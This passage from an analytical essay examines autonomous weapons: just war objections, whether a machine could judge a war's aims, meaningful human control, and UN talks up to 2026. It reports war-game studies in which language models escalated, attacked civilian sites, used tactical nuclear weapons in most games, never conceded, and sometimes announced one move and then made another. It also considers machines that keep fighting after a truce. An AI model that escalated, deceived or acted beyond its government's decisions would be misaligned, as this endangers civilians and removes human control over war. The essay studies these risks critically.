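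Young considers the idea that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. He rejects this as a ground for preferring soldiers, even ideal ones, to weapons. If the idea is right, it helps the weapons' defenders more than their critics, because the killing would then have a human reason behind it.

In 2016 Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers who had raised the right-reasons objection, argued that just war theory should stop requiring states to have the right intention in going to war. Someone who accepts this could still consistently require right intention for individual killings, but could not defend that requirement merely by extending the traditional rule.

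In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers who go to war give up only their right not to be attacked by other people. A commander who sends a machine to kill them therefore breaks an understanding between soldiers and wrongs them herself. Because the commander commits the wrong, this objection does not depend on what the machine intends or need to explain how a machine could act wrongly. Yet few soldiers have agreed to anything so exact, and if the understanding comes from custom, it may change as the weapons spread. Those who think that State A's soldiers lose their protection by fighting for an unjust cause will also doubt that those soldiers can choose who may attack them.

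How far the objections extend depends on whose decision or intention matters, and on whether people had already chosen the war.

| What justice is said to require | Weapons sent into a war people have chosen | Weapons that may start a war |
|---|---|---|
| A proper authority decides on the war | Met by the government's decision | Met only if people approved that kind of war in advance |
| Citizens and beneficiaries can refuse | Met if someone asks them before the war | Lost unless they can still stop the system |
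| The state has the right intention | Met if the cause is not a pretext | Doubtful if nobody foresaw the war |
| The commander has the right intention | Met where her orders are specific | No commander orders the first attack |
| Whatever kills acts for the right reasons | Not met | Not met |
| Only people kill soldiers | Not met | Not met |

Dombrovszki's reply therefore covers only some of the weapons he defends. He says that autonomous weapons escape the traditional rule on intention because politicians and their advisers decide whether to go to war. That holds for State D, where the cabinet decides, but not for Phillips's case, where the system does. The system's designers may have intended to keep their country safe, but they had no intentions about this particular enemy. People could also build a pretext for war into a machine, perhaps by setting a lower threshold for threats from a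 country with valuable oilfields, even though the machine itself has none of a politician's motives for using one, such as winning an election or ruining a rival.

If State D's government chooses the war, the remaining objections concern how its machines kill State A's soldiers. These objections have some weight, but the war can still have a just cause and a proper authority, and Purves and colleagues accept that saving enough lives would outweigh their own objections. If the machines choose the war, State D's citizens also lose their say over whether to fight, and a good result does not restore it. Intercepting an incoming missile would seldom deprive them of that say, because it usually does not commit anyone to a war. A specific order to resist an invasion could also largely avoid the problem.

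A weapon can also move from one kind of deployment to the other during a single war. Suppose some of State A's troops retreat across a river into State C, which is neutral. State D's machines follow them, and State C's border guards open fire. State D's cabinet authorised a war to recover the province, but neither it nor the country's citizens approved a war with State C.

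## Could a more capable machine supply the judgement itself?

If State D's machines had understood what the war was for, they might not have followed the retreating troops into State C. The case against relying on autonomous weapons to achieve a war's aims has mostly been about machines that find targets well but understand little else. Engineers may build better ones. A machine that could foresee State C's reaction, judge a river crossing by its effect on the whole war and recognise a good offer would need much less direction from State D's generals and cabinet.

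Several philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued for trusting machines to do more in war. Their arguments are often good, but most concern how a machine would fight, and only MacIntosh goes much further.

### Fighting better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in 2009 and 2010 that robots could eventually behave more ethically in battle than people do. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, sets out this case before disputing what follows from it. A robot does not get angry or tired, and it may come to aim better than any soldier and process new information faster. It can also take risks to avoid mistakes, because nobody dies if it is destroyed. A soldier who sees a boy holding what may be a toy gun has to decide quickly, but a robot can move closer and look.

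A machine might plausibly behave more ethically than soldiers have, though evidence of soldiers' misconduct does not show that it would. Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on American troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Four per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted to harming non-combatants unnecessarily, and very angry troops were twice as likely to behave unethically. The true rates of harm may be higher, since troops have reason not to confess.

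Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare machines with a person who does not exist, someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. In a common example, a soldier spares children with toy guns because he notices that their mother looks frightened. Heller makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just watched a friend die, and makes the children fifteen-year-old boys. The recruit may well mistake the mother's fear for anger and shoot.

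Heller supports this with laboratory experiments. When police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot men in photographs, they shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. They told armed men from unarmed ones equally well in both groups, but they needed less certainty before shooting a Black man. A machine can learn similar biases from its training data, as Wood points out, though engineers can test for these biases before a war.

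Heller's criticism is persuasive as a warning against comparing real machines with ideal soldiers. But he also insists that autonomous weapons do not really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules people gave them. This helps him answer those who object to machines deciding who dies. It also means he is not describing a machine that could work out what a war requires. If the weapon only applies judgements people made earlier, people still have to make the judgements about the war's aims.

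Heller does consider one objection about going to war, Sharkey's worry that leaders will start wars more readily if their own soldiers are safe. He finds it the most persuasive objection of all and thinks critics have understated it. Experiments by Robert Johns and Graeme Davies in two Western countries found that support for military action also fell as expected deaths among foreign civilians rose. Accurate machines might therefore remove two reasons for restraint, the risk to a country's own soldiers and the risk to foreign civilians. Heller replies that banning autonomous weapons would put the soldiers of a country defending itself, such as Ukraine, in more danger. That is a fair point, but it does not show that the additional wars leaders might start would be just.

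Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons by asking whether an army can fairly impose the risk of a malfunction on civilians who never agreed to it, rather than simply adding up the lives the weapons might save. Their central idea is a "tolerance level", the reliability that morality requires of a system given its cost, the effects of its failures and who would suffer from them. An engineer should build a bridge to survive ordinary floods, but may not be to blame if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. Similarly, it might be permissible to use a weapon that sometimes kills civilians by mistake.

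State A's civilians could object that State D was protecting its soldiers by endangering civilians. Simpson and Müller answer that the civilians should compare their risk with the risk they would face from human troops. They give the example of villagers below a new dam, who could die if it collapses but are still better off if floods used to kill more of them. The weapons must therefore pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and as little risk as technology allows. If they meet both conditions, State D's soldiers and State A's civilians both gain, though the soldiers gain more.

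This comparison assumes that the same war would happen either way. Suppose a civilian in State A would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a war against human troops and a 1 in 2,000 chance in a war against machines. If State D were 20 per cent likely to go to war with troops but 50 per cent likely with machines, the civilian's overall risk would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4,000. Simpson and Müller say that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they list easier wars and weaker popular consent among the objections they have not answered.

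In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the philosopher Erich Riesen builds on Bradley Strawser's defence of piloted drones. Strawser argued that a state fighting justly should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk of death. Riesen extends this principle to psychological harm and to moral risk, the chance of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing. He argues that a state should use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as reliably as weapons under human control.

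Riesen expects the blame for a machine's mistakes to fall on commanders, designers, manufacturers and regulators instead of mostly on young soldiers. He thinks this is better because culpability, like pain, gets disproportionately worse as one person bears more of it. If its badness grew with the square of the amount, one person with ten units would suffer a harm of 100, while ten people with one unit each would suffer a total harm of 10. He adds that sharing the blame cannot make a machine careless, since guilt does not restrain machines. But guilt may restrain the people who deploy them, and a cabinet whose members each feel slightly responsible might let a war continue longer.

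Like Arkin, Riesen takes the justice of the war as given. He also does not claim that armies should use the weapons, all things considered. He argues that State D has a reason to fight its just war with machines, but he does not say whether the machines could decide what the war should achieve.

### Weapons with no need to kill

Wood accepts Arkin's predictions but argues that they count against lethal machines. Armies need to stop enemy soldiers from fighting, which does not always require killing them. If a robot can aim better than a sniper, wait for a clear shot and approach without risking anyone's life, it can usually wound or disarm soldiers instead. The principle of necessity would then forbid armies from building it to kill. In 1868, the states that signed the St Petersburg Declaration renounced exploding bullets because disabling the enemy was enough for victory. A 1977 protocol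 to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and requires states to review new weapons for compliance. Wood infers that a state must show that lethal machines have a real military advantage before deploying them.

Defenders could reply that the machines will not be precise enough to wound without killing. A bullet aimed at the leg can sever an artery, a moving soldier is hard to hit, and a missile can hardly be used just to wound. Wood accepts that some of the wounded would die and that lethal force may sometimes be necessary. But defenders who doubt the machines' precision also give up part of Arkin's case, which relied on it.

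Wood proposes that a machine request a person's permission when it predicts that it will need lethal force. He allows the person to give blanket permission in advance so that asking does not slow the machine. This weakens the proposal considerably, because a hurried commander could give blanket permission every day. His argument is more useful as a presumption that designers should start with the least harmful weapon and justify any more harmful choice.

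Less lethal machines might also help State D reach a settlement. If being killed by machines embitters an enemy, as Roff expects, State A might make peace more readily with a state that had captured most of its soldiers and could send them home. John Canning, an engineer who worked for the US Navy, imagines a machine that takes a soldier's rifle and saws it in half. The soldier would probably find another rifle, so State D would need people or machines to hold prisoners. State D would still have to decide which soldiers to disarm and when to stop.

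### A machine that judges the war

MacIntosh thinks machines could take over much of the judgement as well. He argues that law is meant to have people live by impartial principles, but the people who administer it are biased, tired and weak-willed. Engineers can design a machine calmly, while colleagues check their work and groups with different interests examine it for bias. When the machine acts under pressure, it will follow judgements that people made under much better conditions.

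He applies this to a civil war in which an outside state wants to help one side but fears that its allies would use any weapons it gave them for revenge. Sending autonomous weapons instead might save lives, interrupt the cycle of revenge and so make a lasting peace more likely. The machines' impartiality would then serve the aim of the war as well as the rules for fighting it. The example is plausible, since an army without grudges would remove one common reason for the losers to keep fighting. But the side the machines helped would still govern afterwards, and it could take revenge then unless somebody kept the machines in place to prevent it or persuaded both sides to share power.

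MacIntosh also argues that a machine general might be easier to build than a machine soldier, because recognising objects is harder for computers than following principles. He imagines a program that approves or refuses a mission based on platoon leaders' answers to questions about the danger to soldiers and civilians and the importance of the target. This seems less fanciful than it did in 2016, because programs can now discuss a military plan in ordinary language. However, the platoon leader would still have to make the hardest judgement, which is how important the target is.

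MacIntosh responds to moral complexity by arguing that law and morality often allow more than one acceptable decision. He describes a machine judge that picks at random among the interpretations that the parties to a case propose, then searches earlier cases for an argument to support its choice. If it finds one, it issues the verdict; otherwise it tries another interpretation. He suspects that people who did not know about the random choice would find the verdicts perfectly reasonable. He may be right about many legal disputes, but the method works because the parties already accept the court's authority, and State A and State D have not agreed to any such authority.

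The case for a machine strategist can draw on evidence that MacIntosh does not use. Heller's psychological evidence is about soldiers, but political leaders have similar weaknesses. In a 2002 study, Ifat Maoz and colleagues showed Jewish Israelis a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Participants rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. State D's ministers might reject two thirds of the province partly because State A had offered it, and a machine could assess the terms without that prejudice.

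Experts also have a poor record of predicting politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over many years and found that simple statistical extrapolation often did better. A machine would not need deep wisdom to forecast better than these experts. But a better forecast of State A's behaviour would not determine how many lives the last third of the province is worth.

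### Judgement without a list of rules

Besides objecting that machines cannot act for the right reasons, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that machines cannot make moral judgements well enough. Riesen summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is the product of a list of rules.
2. No list of rules can capture ethical behaviour, which requires judgement.
3. People therefore cannot trust an AI system to behave ethically in battle.

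Philosophers have long defended the claim in the second step. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that however carefully someone writes a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. State D could order its machines to accept any offer of at least two thirds of the province. The order would then need an exception for when State A is expelling people from the remaining third, and perhaps another for when continuing the war would make the expulsions worse. The government could keep adding exceptions without ever covering every case it might face.

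The first step is much weaker now that many systems learn from examples. Engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want and repeatedly adjust millions or billions of numerical settings until the system's answers resemble them. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for calculation, not principles about when to accept a truce. A person's brain may also follow the laws of physics without containing a list of moral principles. So a machine may be able to learn something close to good moral judgement even if nobody can write that judgement down.

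MacIntosh similarly suggests exposing a robot to people's moral reactions and letting it learn to copy them, even if nobody can explain the principle behind those reactions. Riesen instead argues that the weapons don't need moral judgement of their own, because they extend judgements that people have already made, for instance about what counts as surrender or how much harm to civilians is acceptable. He treats whether they can apply these judgements reliably as a matter for testing, not philosophical argument.

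His reply is convincing for decisions that people can make in advance. It is less convincing for an offer of peace, because State D's people cannot have judged terms that nobody had proposed when they built the machine. The machine would have to apply what it had learned to a new case, and it would have few good examples to learn from. Slantchev's count of wars between states would supply only about a hundred. Training on large amounts of text would add memoirs, treaties and histories, but these describe what leaders did, and writers often disagree about whether the leaders were right. A machine trained to copy the American command in Vietnam would have learned to measure progress by the number of enemy dead.

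Better learning creates another difficulty if, as MacIntosh thinks, understanding the law includes knowing when to break it. State D would want its machine to disobey an order to massacre villagers, but not to disregard a truce the cabinet had accepted, even if the machine judged the truce unjust. A machine that always obeyed would lack the moral judgement needed to refuse the massacre, but that same judgement might lead a machine to keep fighting after the truce.

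### What language models have done in war games

The most direct evidence about machines' strategic judgement comes from simulated crises involving language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of writing to generate text. Researchers gave a model the role of a government, described the crisis and asked it to choose among several actions. The models they tested were general-purpose products, not systems an army had built to run a war.

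The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to study which targets the models would attack. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in nuclear crises.

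| Study | Models | Simulated crisis | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a GPT-4 without its later safety training | Eight fictional nations over 14 turns | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | A confrontation between the United States and China | 214 national security experts |
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 | Six fictional nations over 14 turns, in three regions | None |
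| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Two nuclear powers, in 21 games | None |

In Rivera's simulations, all five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their armed forces, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without the later training was the most violent. These models are now old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline.

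Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model. Each nation could take up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, including diplomacy, cyber operations and strikes on military bases, power stations or hospitals. Llama 3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian site in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The choice of model mattered more than the region of the crisis, which made little difference.

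The attacks also became more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall assigned each kind of civilian or partly civilian target an expected number of civilian deaths, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average for the attacks the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A machine that was fairly restrained at the start of State D's war might therefore become less so, which is a problem if nobody reviews its conduct later.

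The experiment has limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. Each estimate of deaths came from only three past attacks. The study did not compare the models with people. It measured which targets the models hit, but not whether their choices brought the conflict to an acceptable end.

Payne's experiment is closer to the problem of ending a war. The models showed fairly sophisticated strategic behaviour, trying to work out what their opponents believed and sometimes announcing one move and then making another. But they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, a losing model reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

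A state that can never concede anything is poorly suited to fighting a just war, because it may have to end the war without complete success. Payne's results are therefore a warning, but 21 games with three models cannot show how all such systems behave, and he did not have people play the same games for comparison. People can escalate too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise involving senior officials, the simulated conflict ended in a catastrophic nuclear exchange. Drinkall cites an argument that abstract computer games encourage escalation because they hide the human suffering war causes. If so, the games themselves may explain some of the escalation Payne found.

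In Lamparth's study, the models' choices broadly resembled those of expert human players, but they differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a discussion among several advisers, the advisers agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the advisers were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions, so a government that wanted a range of advice would not have got it from that model. Even a model that matched the experts could have poor judgement, since the experts might be wrong.

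Machines have done better in games with a clear way of winning. In 2022, researchers at Meta reported that their program Cicero had played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. This suggests that machines can learn to negotiate, and it would be rash to assume that they will remain worse than people at anticipating an enemy. But every Diplomacy player knows what counts as winning, while State D's government may still be arguing about that in the third month of its war.

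### Aims that are not a matter of skill

MacIntosh is optimistic that moral disagreement will shrink. He writes that only a few principles compete to explain what people should do, such as respecting rights, maximising happiness and keeping to mutually beneficial agreements, and that these usually recommend the same conduct. He hopes a theory will eventually unite them.

The principles may well all rule out State D bombing a hospital, but they give much less consistent answers about State A's offer. Someone who cares most about rights may say State D cannot abandon the people in the last third of the province. Someone who wants to maximise happiness may accept the offer because it saves lives. Someone who looks for terms that everyone could reasonably accept may first want to know who would live under State A and whether they could leave. A machine could predict the results of each choice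 perfectly without settling this disagreement.

A machine could apply whichever principle its designers preferred, but some people would reject that principle because they have different interests, and others because they weigh the same losses differently. These disagreements are not mistakes that better software could correct. The inhabitants would also still have a claim to a say in the decision, however skilled the machine was.

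A careful decision by impartial experts can still fail to bring peace. After a war that killed tens of thousands, Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed in 2000 to let an independent commission settle their border. In 2002 the commission awarded the town of Badme to Eritrea. Ethiopia had promised to treat the ruling as final but did not withdraw, and the two governments declared peace only in 2018. A machine might have drawn the border faster, but the dispute continued because one government would not accept the result.

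Machines might help people agree, however. In an experiment that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, groups of British participants gave their opinions on divisive political questions, and a language model wrote statements meant to express their common ground. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the discussions left the groups less divided. People at war will be harder to reconcile than these volunteers. Even so, a similar system might help by suggesting terms that neither government had considered, while leaving the two sides to choose their own aims.

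MacIntosh himself separates giving advice from having a stake in the decision. He thinks an unfeeling machine might be fit to govern people, since they could tell it their goals and ask which rules would best achieve them, but that it should not vote, because nothing matters to it. If it judges that a goal is good, he writes, its judgement is "merely information" for people to consider. On this view, State D's cabinet could learn from its machine that keeping two thirds of the province would save the most lives, but the cabinet would still have to decide how much weight to give those lives against the claims of the people it left behind.

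### Judgement that nobody can test

Even if everyone in State D agreed on the aims, the government would need some reason to trust the machine's judgement about them. Engineers cannot run hundreds of wars to see whether a machine ends them well, the way they can test an interceptor by firing hundreds of missiles at it and counting how many it stops.

Wars between states end too rarely to provide a practical test of whether a machine judges offers of peace reliably. Suppose the machine misjudges an offer with probability *p*, and that each test is independent. It then judges *n* offers correctly in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 per cent requires (0.99)^*n* to be no more than 0.05, which means about 300 correct judgements and no mistakes. At the average rate of Slantchev's 104 wars in 176 years, it would take about 500 years for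 300 wars between states to end.

Real wars would also make poor tests. The machine, the weapons and the governments would all change from one war to the next. A settlement that looks good after one year may collapse after twenty. If State D accepts the offer, it will never find out what would have happened if it had refused, so even historians may disagree about whether the machine was right.

Simpson and Müller use a malaria drug to explain why regulators sometimes need many cases to judge a product. One patient hallucinating after taking the drug does not show whether it is safe enough, because that depends on how many other people took it without harm. Regulators could judge a weapon that has to tell tanks from tractors in the same way, by testing it on thousands of vehicles. No comparable set of cases exists for a machine that decides when to end a war.

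Simulations can provide more cases, but somebody has to decide how the simulated enemy will react. In Drinkall's experiment, before the models took their next turn, another program summarised what the nations had done. A simulation of State D's war would similarly need a model of State A's government, voters and army. If State A kept its promises in the simulation but would break them in reality, State D's machine could score perfectly by accepting State A's offers.

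Human leaders have not passed such a test either. Nobody had measured how well President Truman would judge Japan's offer in August 1945, and a single success would have revealed little about his judgement in general. It would therefore be unfair to reject a machine only because its judgement about ending wars is unproven. But without proof, defenders cannot claim that the machine is better, which was the main reason for letting it replace human judgement.

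Ministers with different backgrounds may notice each other's errors, although they often fail to. But if State D used copies of one model to plan the campaign, assess State A's offer and check that assessment, all three copies might make the same mistake and so appear to confirm it. Models from different companies would help only if they had not learned the same error from similar texts.

State D could gather some evidence by having the machine predict, over several years, how State A would respond to border incidents, sanctions and diplomatic proposals, and comparing its predictions with those of experienced officials. If the machine did consistently better, the cabinet would have good reason to take its predictions seriously in a war. But success at predicting how State A reacts to sanctions is only weak evidence that the machine could predict how State A's government would behave when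 it was losing a province.

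## Which decisions would people have to keep, and could they exercise them?

If State D's cabinet can't test a machine's judgement about peace, it has good reason to make that judgement itself. It doesn't have to approve every shot, since machines can pick out gun positions once people have decided what the attacks should achieve. People have more reason to keep deciding whether to fight, which aims to pursue, when earlier instructions have gone out of date, and what terms to accept. But a minister with the right to make a decision may still have no real chance to make it, because nobody told him in time or events had already settled the matter.

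### Time, knowledge and the power to change course

The four levels of decision differ in what people must find out, how long they have, and what they can still change afterwards.

| Level | What someone has to know in State D's war | Usual time to decide | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What the lorry at the crossing is carrying, and who is near it | Seconds to minutes | The weapon's course, until it hits |
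| Operation | Whether taking the crossing would still help, and who lives beside it | Hours to days | The force's task, if someone can reach it |
| Campaign | How losing the garrison would affect State A's willingness to settle | Days to months | The plan, but not the damage already done |
| Start and end of the war | What State A intends, and what State D's people would accept | Usually days to months, occasionally minutes | Little by State D alone, since State A also has a choice |

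People usually have more time for the larger decisions, which are also the ones they have most reason to keep. However, the information needed for these decisions is harder to get. A camera may show what is in the lorry, but no sensor shows whether State A's government could survive signing a treaty.

Leaders can control an attack closely and still lack the information that matters most. On 2 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain's war cabinet changed the navy's rules so that a submarine could attack the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the exclusion zone around the islands. The attack that evening killed 323 people. Peru's president was promoting a peace plan that day. Margaret Thatcher maintained that news of the plan reached London only after the attack, though her critics doubted this. If she was right, ministers approved an attack on a single ship without knowing about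 a plan that might have ended the war.

Leaders may also have very little time to decide whether to start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the warning. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. Those minutes gave him enough time to doubt the warning, but State D's ministers would have even less time if its border force returned fire within seconds and then pursued the attackers. They could give themselves more time by allowing the machines to defend their own positions but not to cross the border.

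### What the two best-known standards ask for

Article 36, the disarmament organisation that Moyes runs, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. In their paper, Roff and Moyes write that such control requires predictable and reliable technology, and a user who can act in time and has accurate information about the weapon, its surroundings and the result she wants. Someone must also be accountable for what happens. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls the word "meaningful" subjective and ambiguous. She notes that people who say humans lack meaningful control of a machine sometimes mean that it would be unfair to hold those humans responsible for its decisions.

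The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify which levels are appropriate. American diplomats explained in 2018 that the appropriate level could vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

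Suppose an officer from State D sends a drone to spend 30 minutes destroying military lorries on the road to the river crossing. She has tested the drone, knows that civilians have left the area and expects to find only State A's supply column. She has probably exercised an appropriate level of judgement, even though she will not see each lorry before the drone attacks it. Some supporters of meaningful human control would also accept this, while others would want her to watch and be able to call the drone off. Sending the same drone for a month into a town she knew nothing about would fail both standards.

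Neither standard helps her decide whether State D should attack the supply column at all, when the garrison might be more willing to leave if it were allowed to eat. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves for the operator. But that person operates a platform or a weapon and does not decide what State D should demand from State A. An army could comply with the directive in every attack even if its government never reconsidered the war.

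Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give a broader, more philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They require that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that somebody involved in its design or use understand it and be able to answer for it. If State D's cabinet accepted a truce and its machines went on attacking, the machines would be outside human control, even if every attack went as designed, because they would no longer be responding to the relevant reasons. The account requires the machines to follow the cabinet's reasons but does not specify when the cabinet should revise them.

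In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made no similar statement about letting machines start a conventional war or decide when to end one.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The UN expert group's text of September 2026 is also mainly about attacks. Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, that the text's description of the weapons covers components that merely operate together. A sensor might detect a lorry, a program elsewhere might classify it, and the nearest drone might attack it. The drone's supervisor might then not know why the program selected that lorry.

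The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats preparing for November's review conference that the resulting text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under either wording, people exercise control to keep the fighting lawful, which does not help them decide when it should end.

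States still disagree about how much control the text requires. Reuters reported that the United States had sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own methods of control.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants firmer limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on people who are wounded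 or surrendering.

These limits would return many target decisions to people. State D's machines could destroy the garrison's guns, but only a person could decide to attack its soldiers or a civilian lorry carrying ammunition. The proposal is therefore much more specific about human control than a requirement for "appropriate" judgement. It would give people less control over the war's direction, because machines that attack only tanks could still follow those tanks into State C.

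The ICRC also wanted the group to keep a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch says the adopted text dropped all four terms. The chair says the text still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and expected effects in different circumstances. This understanding helps an officer decide whether to send a drone, but a government also needs a traceable record to learn later why a campaign went wrong.

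Before the November conference, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (WGCU, 2026) reported that at least 50 countries wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The convention works by consensus, so neither side could outvote the other. The states agreed to two more years of work, during which government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty immediately. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for such negotiations.

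At the end of 2026, no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war still bind the states and soldiers that use them. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’* still gave "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the official US position in November. Because this is a department's policy, a later administration could change it without consulting other countries.

Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, thinks states are unlikely to prohibit autonomous weapons and proposes adjusting the law of war to govern them better. He uses proportionality as his main example because it requires complex judgement about context, which would be difficult for an AI-operated weapon. A person who approves an ordinary attack judges its proportionality shortly beforehand. But if a machine chooses when to attack, three days after a person approved it, the law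 might have to specify who judges proportionality and when someone must repeat that judgement. For instance, a new rule could require State D's officer to reassess her drone's task if families began returning to the road.

### Deciding in advance

If people will not have time to decide during the fighting, they might decide beforehand. Devitt proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. She intends it for situations where many machines act at once, where machines act too fast for people to follow, and where machines act so slowly that people stop paying attention, such as when an unmanned submarine does nothing of interest for weeks.

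In Devitt's proposal, commanders would first work with the machines in training, exercises and simulations. Engineers could slow down a fast cyber defence so that people could examine each choice, or speed up a submarine's weeks of waiting. The commanders would then consult experts, set out in a directive which future actions they authorise, and accept responsibility for them. This is a sensible way to make time for careful thought, which, as she points out, people cannot speed up as they can a drilled reaction. Her chapter leaves the specific legal and ethical limits to whoever writes each directive.

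People intervene when they write a directive, because it determines what the machines will do. But like any permission given in advance, a directive can go out of date. Suppose State D's directive tells its force to stop State A's columns inside the province and to halt if the cabinet announces a truce. If a column arrives, the machines carry out a decision that people made with that event in mind. But if State A's government falls and its successor offers to withdraw, nobody has decided what the machines should do while the offer is pending.

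Devitt's own account of responsibility supports this limit. She writes that people are not morally responsible for a decision if they could not have foreseen its outcome. By that standard, the officers who signed the directive are responsible for attacks on the columns they expected, but much less clearly responsible for wrecking an offer nobody had imagined. They could still be at fault for giving the machines such long-lasting permission.

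The medical comparison also shows how to improve the proposal. In *Enough* (2004), Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued that living wills had largely failed, partly because people find it hard to know what they will want in circumstances they have never experienced. They preferred a simpler document that names someone to decide. State D could similarly name an officer who must reconsider the directive at set times and after certain events, such as an offer of talks or fighting near a neutral border. The comparison has another limit, since a patient's directive governs her own treatment, while State D's would govern attacks on people who never agreed to it.

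Machines could sometimes alert the officer themselves. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an Australian surveillance boat that crosses the ocean by itself but hands control to a remote operator when it needs to avoid a collision. A change of mood in State A's cabinet is harder to define and detect than a nearby ship, and nothing at the river crossing would prompt a machine to check for one. Diplomats and ministers would have to tell the officer, who would then need a way to reach the force or have to wait for its orders to expire.

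Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, describe a more automatic arrangement. They would register each AI system, including autonomous weapons, to an identifiable person or organisation and attach machine-readable legal instructions to it. Each time the system acted, software would check these instructions using the law then in force. If State D signed a truce and entered it in the instructions, its machines might comply within seconds, an improvement on orders written months earlier. But a truce offer that the cabinet is still considering does not change the law, so the check would not detect it.

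Diplomats have already argued over permission given in advance. In the United Nations transcript from the expert group's final day, Turkey said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. It also said human control need not be constant or direct at every phase. If other states read the text the same way, an advance directive could satisfy it, however much had happened since someone signed the directive.

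### Whether people really check

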